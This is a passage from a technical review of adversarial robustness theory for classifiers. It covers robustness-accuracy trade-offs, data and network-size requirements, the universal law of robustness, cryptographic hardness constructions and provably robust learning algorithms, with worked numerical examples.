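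Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, proved a lower bound on a different quantity. They took the robust error of the best classifier and subtracted the ordinary error of the Bayes classifier. In the worst case this difference is positive even when the developer knows the distribution exactly. Its size depends on two properties of the task. The exponent β measures how smoothly the probability of a label varies in its roughest direction, and α measures how rare the inputs with nearly even odds are. For αβ < 1, the cost is of order

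ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

and for αβ > 1 it is of order ε. With β = 1 and α = ½, the cost is of order ε^(3/4), or about 0.03 at ε = 0.01 if the constant factor is 1.

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy arises where the more likely label switches back and forth over short distances, as in the striped example. A classifier that ignores a switch misclassifies some inputs even without an attack, while one that follows it adds a boundary that an attacker can push nearby inputs across.

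A simple case shows how both results can hold. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an input x has label 1 with probability x. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 above ½ and 0 below it, and is wrong 25% of the time. A classifier that switches at c has a robust error of

½(1 − c + ε)² + ½(c + ε)²

This is smallest at c = ½, so the best robust classifier is the Bayes classifier itself and loses no clean accuracy. Its robust error is (½ + ε)², or 26.01% at ε = 0.01. The extra 1.01 points are unavoidable because some inputs lie within reach of any boundary. Morris and colleagues prove a limit on how far the boundary has to move, while Zhang, Peng and Yang measure how much error the attack still adds once the boundary is in the best place.

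Another difference is that Morris and colleagues fix the distribution and then let the budget shrink, so C can depend on the distribution. Zhang, Peng and Yang fix the budget and then look for the worst distribution, whose switches can be just fine enough that robustness at that budget substantially reduces accuracy.

Zhang, Peng and Yang found a conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy when a classifier is learned from N examples. For some budgets, a method that reduces ordinary error at the best possible rate on every task in their class cannot also reduce robust error at the best possible rate. In their example with a single input value and a budget of 1/√N, the penalty is a factor of order N^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million examples, ignoring constants. Both excess errors still approach zero as N grows.

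We can learn little about photographs from either paper. Zhang, Peng and Yang assume that inputs occur everywhere in the cube with at least some minimum density, while real photographs occupy almost none of it. Together with a smoothly varying label probability, this assumption rules out classes separated by a gap, so the lower bound does not contradict Yang and colleagues. Morris and colleagues also require the density to be positive everywhere. For smooth boundaries, their constant C typically grows in proportion to the dimension. In a cube with sides of length 1, the bound at 8/255 for 3,072 values would be 96 if the remaining factor were 1. Their finite-data version requires more than 10^6,900 examples at that budget, again ignoring constants.

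### The measured cost

It is easier to establish how much accuracy existing robust networks lose. Research on robustness usually reports a robust network's clean accuracy without an ordinary network's for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides the comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench rankings. The rankings cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). Each gap below is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

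| Data and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap, in points | Mean gap, exact design matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

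The matching is imperfect. Bunzel found a baseline for 184 of the models, but for 94 of these it was a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. The baselines come from papers and public model collections, so training methods also differ. About a quarter of the robust models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 used extra training data, which may hide part of the loss in accuracy. Only two of the 184 models beat their baseline, both by about 0.4 points. One was an ImageNet model, and for some ImageNet designs Bunzel took the baseline from an older training recipe although a better one was available.

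The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison is a large network by Amini and colleagues from 2024, the latest year in the ranking. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy, 5.9 points higher. If the robust figure is accurate, that much robustness requires losing at most 5.9 points of clean accuracy.

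This network has much higher clean and robust accuracy than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues on the same pictures and at the same budget, so much of the early loss of accuracy came from the methods of the time. The newer network's robust error of 24.7% consists of 6.4 points of natural error and 18.3 points of boundary error. Correcting every mistake on unaltered pictures would therefore remove at most about a quarter of its failures under attack.

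## How much data and how large a network does robustness need?

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a developer has to find it from a limited number of examples, and the network has to be large enough to compute it. Yang and colleagues suspected that robust networks generalise poorly, and an earlier experiment supports this. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks on almost all of its training pictures but on only 47% of test pictures. The network classified about 87% of unaltered test pictures correctly, so most of the failure to generalise appeared only under attack.

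### A task that one example can teach

Schmidt and colleagues analysed how much data is needed for robustness in a simple task with two classes. Class +1 is a Gaussian cloud of inputs centred on a vector θ, and class −1 is an identical cloud centred on −θ. Each input has n values, each with noise of standard deviation σ. The length of θ is √n, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The learner has to find θ from examples.

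One example is enough for ordinary accuracy if σ is at most a small multiple of n^(1/4). The learner multiplies the example x by its label y and uses the result, which is θ plus noise, as the weights of a linear classifier. On a new input, the θ parts reinforce each other, while the noise in the weights is unrelated to the noise in the input, so the two mostly cancel. If n = 3,072, σ = 4 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1, the score averages about 3,072 on the correct side with a standard deviation of about 914, and the classifier mislabels roughly 0.04% of inputs.

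An ℓ∞ attacker can shift a linear score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights does not cancel in that sum, which is 3,072 for a classifier that uses θ itself but about 10,100 for the one-example classifier. At ε = 0.3, the attack removes less than a third of the θ classifier's average score, leaving it almost 10 standard deviations from an error. It removes nearly all of the one-example classifier's average score, so that classifier errs on about 48% of inputs. Averaging over four examples reduces the noise enough to lower the robust error to about 0.2%.

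In general, if ε is below a small constant, about ε²√n examples are enough to train a robust classifier. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, at the largest permitted σ, no learning method can do much better than guessing with fewer than about ε²√n/ln n examples. Both bounds ignore constant factors.

Their proof draws θ at random. Let z be the learner's best estimate of θ after N examples. Given those examples, a new input from class +1 follows a Gaussian distribution centred on z, and one from class −1 follows a Gaussian of the same shape centred on −z. An attacker who subtracts z from inputs in class +1 and adds it to inputs in class −1 makes the two distributions coincide, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The attack stays within the budget if no entry of z is larger than ε. A typical entry has size √(N/(σ² + N)), and the largest of n entries is about √(2 ln n) times that. The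 attack therefore works until N reaches about ε²σ²/(2 ln n), which grows roughly as √n because σ² does.

This limit differs from the one that Tsipras and colleagues proved, because here a robust and accurate classifier exists and can be learned with more data. The lower bound is also very weak for inputs of ordinary size. With n = 3,072, σ = 4 and ε = 0.3, it comes to 0.09 examples. At the same ε, n would have to be in the tens of billions for the bound to reach 100 examples.

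The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second task, every value is exactly +1 or −1 and matches the example's class slightly more often than not. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers need many more to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples that a network needed for robustness on MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

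Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on growing subsets of real pictures. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers in *It Is All About Data* and also concluded that robustness takes more examples than accuracy alone, especially for high-dimensional data. They warn that most of the theory uses simple artificial distributions, such as the two above.

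### Learning a classifier from outside the class

Learning theory offers guarantees that hold for any distribution of data. It describes a learner by the class of classifiers the learner chooses from, such as all linear classifiers. A class shatters a set of points if its members can give them every possible combination of two labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points but never four, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers of n values have VC dimension n + 1. A class can be learned in the ordinary sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the learner can then learn it by picking the member with the fewest errors on the training examples.

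Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is also enough for robust learning, whatever changes the attacker is allowed to make. But the learner sometimes has to output a classifier from outside the class, which theorists call improper learning. For some classes, every method that outputs only classifiers from the class fails, even with unlimited data and a perfectly robust classifier in the class.

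The counterexample starts from 3m inputs, so far apart that an attacker cannot move two of them to the same point. Each classifier outputs "plus" everywhere except at m isolated points, its holes, one within the attacker's reach of each of m inputs. There is one classifier for every choice of m inputs, and no two classifiers share a hole. The VC dimension is only 1, because if a classifier labels two points "minus", both are its holes, and no other classifier has either hole, so every classifier gives the two points the same label.

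Now suppose the data consist of 2m of these inputs, all labelled "plus". One classifier has all its holes near the other m inputs, so it is perfectly robust. A learner who has seen m examples can pick a classifier with no holes near them, but its m holes must then lie near the 2m unseen inputs, and the learner cannot know which of those belong to the data. On average, half the holes are near inputs that do, so an attacker succeeds on about a quarter of the data. Joining such classes for every m gives a single class from which a learner cannot reliably pick a robust classifier, however many examples there are.

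The majority vote of any three classifiers outputs "plus" everywhere, because no two classifiers share a hole. This combined classifier is perfectly robust, but it is not in the class.

The 2019 method also uses majority votes, but the number of examples in its guarantee can grow exponentially with the VC dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to linear growth with a simpler method, which draws many random samples from the training data, trains a robust classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. Any one of these classifiers may misclassify some altered version of most inputs. But on average, only a small share of them misclassify the same altered input, so the majority vote is usually correct.

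In the worst case, a class of VC dimension v still needs at least 2^(v+1) − 1 training runs, or 2,047 for v = 10, and Montasser proved that no amount of data makes up for fewer. For linear classifiers, a number proportional to v is enough. The guarantee also assumes that each run finds a classifier with the fewest possible errors under attack, which adversarial training only approximates. It gives no useful bound for most modern image networks, because their VC dimension far exceeds the number of training pictures.

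### The universal law of robustness

A function with N adjustable parameters can usually fit N labels, just as N equations can usually be solved for N unknowns. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more. If a function with p parameters fits N noisy labels in n dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then

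Lipschitz constant ≥ about √(N·n / p)

Inputs here have length about 1 and labels lie between −1 and 1. The formula omits logarithmic factors and a constant factor that depends on how closely the function fits the noise. With p = N, the Lipschitz constant must be about √n. To keep it from growing with the dimension, p must be about N·n.

The argument is easiest to follow when the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1. Take one function f with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before anyone draws the data. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure, which limits how often f strays from its average:

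Pr[ |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ] ≤ 2·exp(−n·t² / (2cL²))

where c is a constant of the distribution. To fit the labels, f must equal +1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest. Its average is at least 1 away from one of these values, so f must stray by at least 1 on about N/2 independent inputs. Ignoring constants, the chance of this is exp(−N·n/L²).

A family of M functions has at most M times that chance of containing one that fits. Some member is therefore likely to fit only if ln M is at least about N·n/L², so L must be at least about √(N·n/ln M). A network with p weights of 32 bits each can compute at most 2^(32p) different functions, so ln M is at most about 22p. Substituting this bound for ln M gives the law.

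A simple construction shows that the law is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost always at least 1 apart. Bubeck and Sellke center a smooth bump on each training input. Each bump is as high as the input's label and falls to zero before it reaches another training input. The sum of the bumps fits every label, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't depend on N or n. Storing the inputs and labels takes N(n + 1) numbers.

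CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, so N·n is about 1.5 × 10^8. For a network with 1.5 million parameters, the law gives a Lipschitz constant L of at least about 10, up to constants. A score of +1 or −1 cannot change sign within a distance of 1/L, so with L = 10 the label stays the same within a tenth of the picture's length. For a picture of length 27.7, this distance is 2.8, well above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An L of 55 would be enough for that budget, and if the omitted constants were 1, the law would allow it for any network with more than 50,000 parameters.

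The proven constants are weaker still. Peter (2026) gives an explicit version in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, but did not try to optimise its constants. For Gaussian inputs, this version lowers the bound from 10 to at most 0.01. Any function that fits both labels on such inputs already has a larger Lipschitz constant, so the theorem rules nothing out at this size. It is useful for showing how the requirement grows with the data and the dimension.

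### Whether real data meet the law's assumptions

It is doubtful that photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Under isoperimetry in 3,072 dimensions, a smooth function such as overall brightness would be almost the same for every picture, but photographs vary a lot in brightness. The theorem also allows mixtures of groups that each satisfy the condition, but whether photographs divide into such groups is an open question. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption. Its parameter-based bound no longer depends on the dimension and is about √(N/p), which is 0.18 for the CIFAR-10 network above.

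The law also needs noise in the labels, because without it a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly. The labels of photographs contain few outright errors, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest counting the hard part of the task as noise, measured by the test error of a reasonably good ordinary network. They also note that stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids the law. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the law.

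Finally, the weights must not be too large. The proof relies on a limit to how many functions a network can compute, and unlimited weights remove that limit. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that the law holds without a limit on weights for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear activations. Each hidden ReLU unit bends the function along a flat boundary, and bends along different boundaries cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant L therefore cannot have a bend sharper than 2L, however large the weights are. This makes it possible to count the functions directly and show that, with m hidden units, the Lipschitz constant must be at least about √(N/m), up to a logarithmic factor.

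Even if photographs satisfy isoperimetry, they may do so only in a lower effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways they vary. This effective dimension then replaces n. If it were 40 for CIFAR-10, N·n would fall to 2 million, and the bound for the 1.5-million-parameter network would fall from 10 to about 1.2.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, which has 60,000 training pictures. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts that robustness needs roughly 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the 60,000 obtained by simply counting equations, but Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative. The experiments used ℓ∞ attacks and measured robust accuracy on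 test pictures, whereas the law concerns the ℓ2 norm and the fit to training data.

For ImageNet, they took an effective dimension of around 2,000 and concluded that robust networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with at most a billion in the robust networks of 2021. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. With 14 million pictures, that gives only 560 million parameters, which the largest of those networks already had. The prediction therefore depends almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure reliably. (A distribution confined to a small region also behaves as if its dimension were higher, which makes such estimates harder to use.)

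### A version for classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure for a classifier, because multiplying its scores by 1,000 makes the constant 1,000 times larger without changing any label. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, used the average distance from an input to the decision boundary instead. For a classifier that fits its training labels better than any member of its family can fit new data, they proved that this distance is at most of order

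√(p / (N·n))

when p is at least N, and p here stands for the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the family. With p = N, the average distance is of order 1/√n. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is 0.5 if the constants are 1, the same as the usual budget.

They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each fitted at least 99% of its training pictures, then used attacks of increasing size to estimate the distance to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, both this distance and test accuracy rose with width and then levelled off. This agrees with the law but is a weak test of it, because the fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and wider networks may be more stable for other reasons.

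### Why size is not sufficient

Under the law's assumptions, a smooth fit requires a large network, but a network can have more than N·n parameters and still be fragile. Peter describes a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer. These models remain non-robust at every size by that study's measure of sensitivity. Another kind of simplified network reached the smoothness that the law allows once it had more than about N·n parameters. von Berg and colleagues leave open whether a similar guarantee holds for classifiers.

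A smooth fit to the training data is also weak evidence that a function will work on new inputs. The function built from bumps is robust around every training picture, but it has only memorised them, and its output is close to zero for most pictures far from all of them.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that high robust accuracy can require a far larger network on new data than on training data. They studied ReLU networks on tasks with two well-separated classes, for which a robust classifier always exists. A moderately large network can reach high robust accuracy on the training data, but unless its size is exponential in n, a fixed gap can remain between its robust accuracy on training data and on new data. This result must concern the hardest tasks, since one weight is enough to separate two classes that differ clearly in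 one pixel.

A counting argument shows why separated classes can require such large networks. The cube of pictures has 2^3,072 corners, and any two of them are a distance of 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. The classes are therefore well separated under any labelling of the corners, and a robust classifier exists for any ε below ½. But there are 2^(2^3,072) ways to label the corners, and a network with p weights of 32 bits can compute at most 2^(32p) functions. For most of these labellings, a network that is right on every corner needs more than 10^923 weights. It needs that many even if it isn't robust, because the labels have no pattern to learn.

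Photographs do have patterns, and they may vary in far fewer than 3,072 ways. Li and colleagues proved that if the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension k, a network of size exponential in k is enough. If the size were exactly e^k, it would be about 3 million for k = 15 and 2 × 10^17 for k = 40.

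## Can a robust classifier exist and still be infeasible to learn?

With unlimited computing time, a learner could often find a robust classifier from a modest number of examples. It could list every candidate classifier, attack each one in every permitted way on every training example, and discard those that fail. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, proved that the number of examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose there are 2^3,072 (about 10^925) candidates and one is perfectly robust. A candidate that fails on more than 1% of inputs passes on N examples with probability below 0.99^N, so about 212,000 examples are enough to eliminate all such candidates with 95% confidence, but no computer could test that many candidates.

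Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn constructed a task for which every method, including any that avoids the list, takes exponentially long in a standard model of learning.

### Learning from averages

In the statistical-query model, a learning algorithm receives averages over the data distribution instead of individual examples. For each query, it chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average with an error of at most τ. Answering T queries from real data takes roughly T/τ² examples. Most standard training methods fit this model. Gradient descent, for example, fits because each step uses only the average slope of the loss.

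The construction hides the difference between two classes where averages barely register it. A simple version uses two ways of drawing a number:

- A gives +1 or −1, each with probability ½.
- B gives 0 with probability ⅔, and +√3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each.

Both have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and an average cube of 0, as does the standard bell curve, so these averages can't be used to tell them apart. Yet every value of A is at least 0.73 from every value of B. The real construction uses more points, so that many more averages agree, and blurs each point slightly.

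Inputs in the first class follow A along k hidden directions, and inputs in the second class follow B along the same directions. In every other direction, both classes follow the bell curve. Someone who knows the hidden directions can classify robustly, because the gaps along them combine into a distance that grows as √k. An algorithm without this information has to search among exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices of the hidden directions, and one query can detect only a tiny fraction of them.

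So far the task is hard even without an attacker. To make it easy when there is no attacker, Bubeck and colleagues added one more value to each input, which is 0 for the first class and a small number ρ for the second. A linear classifier can read the label from this value. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget above ρ can overwrite it, which leaves the classifier with only the other values, and these are as hard to learn from as before.

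About n examples are enough to determine a robust classifier for this task, but a statistical-query algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in a power of n, even if the query tolerance τ is exponentially small. The robust classifier withstands changes of length up to nearly √(ln n), while the inputs have length about √n. For n = 3,072, these lengths are 2.8 and 55, ignoring constants.

The theorem does not cover algorithms that use individual examples, such as one that copies the label of the nearest training input. A few problems, all involving linear equations in finite arithmetic, are exponentially hard for statistical queries but easy for other algorithms. Bubeck and colleagues believe their task is hard for every efficient algorithm, but they could not prove it.

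### Hardness from cryptography

A second construction covers all efficient algorithms, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from a truly random one. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes one class out of truly random strings and the other out of generated ones.

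A robust classifier exists because generated strings are rare. A generator that stretches 1,536 bits to 3,072 has at most 2^1,536 outputs, and a random string is within 300 flips of one of them with probability below 10^−35. A classifier can therefore label everything within 150 flips of a generated string as "generated", and on nearly every input its label will stay the same after up to 150 flips. But no efficient algorithm can compute this classifier, since it would break the generator by distinguishing its outputs from random strings.

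The next step uses a generator with a secret key, which is the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone with the key can recognise generated strings efficiently, but a learner who sees only examples cannot. As before, an extra bit reveals the label, which makes the task easy when there is no attacker.

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed a gap in this argument, which is that the classifier is efficient only when the attacker flips a handful of bits. The key identifies only unaltered strings, so the classifier has to undo the flips by trying every combination. With 3,072 bits, there are about 5 billion combinations of three flips and 2 × 10^28 of ten.

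They closed the gap with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it even if some bits flip. Each input encodes a random string x and one more bit. That bit is F(x) for the first class and the opposite for the second, where F is a function with a secret key whose values look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. A classifier that has the key can decode the input, compute F(x) and check the bit, even if the attacker flips an eighth of the bits. Each input also starts with a bit that gives its label, which makes ordinary learning trivial. Once the attacker overwrites that bit, the learner has to predict F and can do no better than guess.

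This version assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. That is a minimal assumption in cryptography. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler construction that starts from any hard learning problem, repeats every bit an odd number of times and appends the label. With five copies of each bit, two flips cannot change any majority vote, but one flip can corrupt the appended label, so a robust learner would have to solve the original hard problem.

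Degwekar and colleagues distinguish five situations that a task can be in:

| Situation | An example |
|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Pictures from a smooth generator (Fawzi and colleagues) |
| A robust classifier exists, but none is efficient to run | The coded task, with F replaced by a function that nobody can compute efficiently |
| An efficient one exists, but finding it takes much more data than ordinary learning | Two Gaussian clouds (Schmidt and colleagues) |
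| The data are sufficient, but training takes too long | The coded task with a secret key |
| An efficient algorithm can find one from a modest amount of data | Two concentric spheres |

They also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn, it can be used to build a one-way function. The robust classifier can tell the two classes' distributions of attacked inputs apart, but no efficient algorithm can do so without it. By a known theorem, any such pair of distributions can be used to build a one-way function. Hardness of this kind therefore exists if and only if one-way functions do. If no task were hard in this way, encryption with a shared secret key would be insecure.

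This makes them optimistic about natural tasks. It would be very surprising if photographs of animals gave rise to a cipher, so if a robust classifier exists for photographs, there is probably an efficient way to find it.

However, their definition of hardness is extreme, which weakens the argument. It requires a single efficient attacker who reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. CIFAR-10 is not hard in this sense, since the best network in Bunzel's comparison keeps about 75% robust accuracy on ten classes. The converse does not establish whether raising that figure to 99% is feasible.

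### A threshold for simple rules

Gourdeau and colleagues also found tasks where unlimited computing power would not help, because the examples do not contain the necessary information. They used the error-region definition, under which the classifier must give the correct answer for the altered input.

In the simplest case, the correct rule outputs either the first bit of the input or the second. If the two bits are equal in all the data, no number of examples can reveal which rule is correct. An attacker who flips one of the bits creates an input on which the rules disagree, so any classifier gets that input wrong under one of the rules. Gourdeau and colleagues extended this argument to show that if the data may follow any distribution, no feasible number of examples is enough to learn a classifier that is robust to even one flipped bit, except for trivial sets of rules.

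Evenly distributed inputs make learning less demanding. Suppose there are two candidate rules, each of which outputs "yes" only if all the bits in its own set of 40 are on. A random input satisfies a given rule with probability 2^−40, so a million examples will almost certainly all be labeled "no" under both rules.

Now suppose the attacker can flip 20 bits. On 81% of random inputs, at least one of the rules already has 20 or more of its 40 bits on, so the attacker can turn on the rest. That rule's answer becomes yes, while the other rule's answer almost always stays no. Either output from the classifier is then wrong under one of the rules, so its adversarial risk, averaged over the two, is at least 40%.

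With a budget of ρ flips, the same argument works for rules of length 2ρ, and examples labelled "yes" appear about once in 2^(2ρ) draws. This number of draws is bounded by a fixed power of n exactly when ρ is at most a constant times log n. For n = 3,072, log₂ n is about 12. A budget of 12 flips means about 17 million draws, and a budget of 50 means about 10^30. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) proves that the number of examples must grow exponentially with ρ, and extends this result to larger families that include linear classifiers.

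Below the threshold, Gourdeau and colleagues proved that efficient robust learning is possible. If the rule is short, the learner can identify it exactly by starting with all n bits and crossing out every bit that is off in an example labelled "yes". For a rule on 10 bits, about one random input in 1,024 is labelled "yes", and 20 of these almost always eliminate all the irrelevant bits, so about 20,000 examples are enough. If the rule is much longer than the attacker's budget, the attacker can rarely change an input enough to satisfy it, so a classifier that always outputs "no" is robust.

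The impossibility above the threshold depends on the definition of failure and on the learner receiving only random examples. Under the corrupted-instance definition, which compares the output with the original input's label, a classifier that always answers no has a risk of only 2^−40 in the example above. A learner that can request the correct label for inputs of its choice can identify any such rule in 3,072 requests by turning all the bits on and then switching them off one at a time.

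### Networks of a fixed size

Fixing a network's size in advance can also make a robust classifier impossible to learn. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2025) proves that for some tasks, every ReLU network of a given size is either inaccurate or unstable, although a network of a different size is both accurate and stable.

In these tasks, the correct label depends only on the first input value, x₁, and alternates between 0 and 1 in bands that narrow as x₁ approaches zero. The second value, x₂, is a tiny number δ when the label is 1 and zero when it is 0, so a network of any size can fit all the data by multiplying x₂ by 1/δ. But an attacker can erase this clue by changing x₂ by δ, and the network then has to use x₁.

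As x₁ varies, a ReLU network's output is made up of straight pieces, and the network's size limits how many. One hidden layer of 10 units gives at most 11 pieces, so the output crosses the threshold between the labels at most 11 times. On 100 points with alternating labels, such a network gets at least 44 wrong, though a large enough network can classify every band correctly.

Adversarial training cannot help, because the limit applies to every network of the given size. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the size of a stable network must depend on the data. The universal law of robustness also links size to the amount of data, but by a different argument.

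The theorem's numbers make it a poor explanation for failures on photographs. It applies once the number of examples exceeds

C · [(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1) …]^(3/2)

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the widths of the hidden layers, and the proof takes C to be more than two million. For two hidden layers of 1,000 units, this is over 10^15 examples. The bands are then so thin that the theorem guarantees the other network's stability only for changes below 10^−80, far finer than anything an 8-bit picture can store.

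According to a second theorem in the same paper, for some training sets a network that nearly minimises the training loss exists, but no algorithm can reliably compute even its outputs on the training data. Randomised algorithms can succeed with probability at most ½. An algorithm can read any finite number of digits of each input, but not all of them, so it cannot distinguish an x₂ of exactly zero from a sufficiently small δ. This difference determines whether a network of the given size can fit the labels.

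Bastounis and colleagues connect this theorem to work by Colbrook, Antun, Hansen and others on problems that algorithms can solve only up to some accuracy. The barrier arises because the inputs are arbitrary real numbers. An algorithm can read an 8-bit picture exactly, so for photographs the more relevant question is how long the computation takes.

### When the attacker faces the hard problem

Computational limits can also protect the defender if they stop an attacker from finding the failures that the geometric theorems guarantee. However, Degwekar and colleagues cite work, including a paper by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, in which an attacker can sometimes find these failures efficiently. The polynomial-time attacks on inputs with independent values are one example.

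For other tasks, adversarial examples can exist but be infeasible to find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) starts with any classifier that is usually right but can be made wrong on many inputs by changing a limited number of values. It then constructs a related task and a classifier for it. An attacker with unlimited computing power can fool the new classifier about as often as the original, but an attacker with realistic computing power succeeds no more often than the original classifier erred without an attack.

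Digital signatures illustrate how this is possible. Suppose every genuine input carries a code that only its sender can produce, and the classifier rejects any input whose code does not match. Misclassified inputs with valid codes may exist close to genuine ones, but an attacker would have to forge a signature to use them. (This counts a rejection as safe, and photographs of a road do not come signed.)

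The same paper proves that realistic attackers can do much worse than unlimited ones only if some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, even on typical instances. Existing image classifiers show no sign of being protected this way, since gradient attacks usually succeed against them.

### Algorithms with guarantees

Efficient algorithms can provably learn robust classifiers for some kinds of data. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) gives such an algorithm for inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution in n dimensions. It works in the agnostic learning setting, where the labels may be noisy and need not follow any rule.

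The algorithm competes with all classifiers that keep their decision boundaries away from most inputs. A classifier has boundary profile K if, for every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lies within r of its boundary. A single flat boundary has a profile below 1, for example. For a chosen r and a tolerance e, the algorithm outputs a classifier with two properties:

- Its ordinary error is at most e above the lowest error of any classifier with profile K.
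- At most a constant times Kr of inputs lie within r of its boundary.

Its running time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, is

n^(K²/e² + K⁴r²/e⁴)

Earlier algorithms fitted a polynomial to the labels and classified an input as positive if the polynomial exceeded a threshold there. The resulting classifiers were accurate, but the polynomial could cross the threshold close to many inputs. Limiting how much the polynomial varies within r of a typical input could help, but computing its maximum over a ball is intractable in the worst case.

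Lange and colleagues avoid that computation by fitting a polynomial Q(x, a) with one extra variable a, and requiring it to rise at least as fast in a as it can change in x:

‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

Now take any point y within r of x. Moving from (y, 0) to (x, r) raises a by r and shifts the input by at most r, so the rise from a at least cancels any fall from the shift. The same reasoning in the other direction gives a lower bound, and together they bracket the prediction at every such y:

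Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r)

The algorithm keeps the average width of this bracket small. The classifier can change its answer within r of x only if its threshold falls inside the bracket, which is unlikely for a random threshold when the bracket is narrow. The full algorithm allows small violations of the condition, smooths the polynomial and combines several thresholds. (Lange and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, proposed the extra variable.)

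For fixed K and e, the running time is a fixed power of n, but the exponent can be very large. With n = 3,072, K = 1 and e = 0.1, the first term alone gives 3,072^100, or about 10^349 steps. When Kr is no larger than about e, the running time nearly matches a statistical-query lower bound for learning the same classifiers without any robustness requirement, so robustness is not the main reason the running time is so long.

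The Gaussian assumption is much harder to remove. Lange and colleagues extend the result to a broader family of smooth, single-peaked distributions, but only if an unproved claim about polynomial approximation holds. They also show that, without any assumption about the data, learning can take exponentially many examples. The inputs could be exponentially many points, all far apart and labelled arbitrarily, so a learner could not infer one point's label from the others.

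They describe another algorithm from 2026 that starts from a finished classifier and works for any data distribution. If the classifier's boundary is as far from most inputs as its supplier claims, the algorithm returns a similar classifier with a guarantee of robustness. Otherwise it may reject the classifier. The guaranteed distance is smaller than the claimed one by a factor of about √n, or 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and no algorithm can improve on this factor by more than logarithmic terms.

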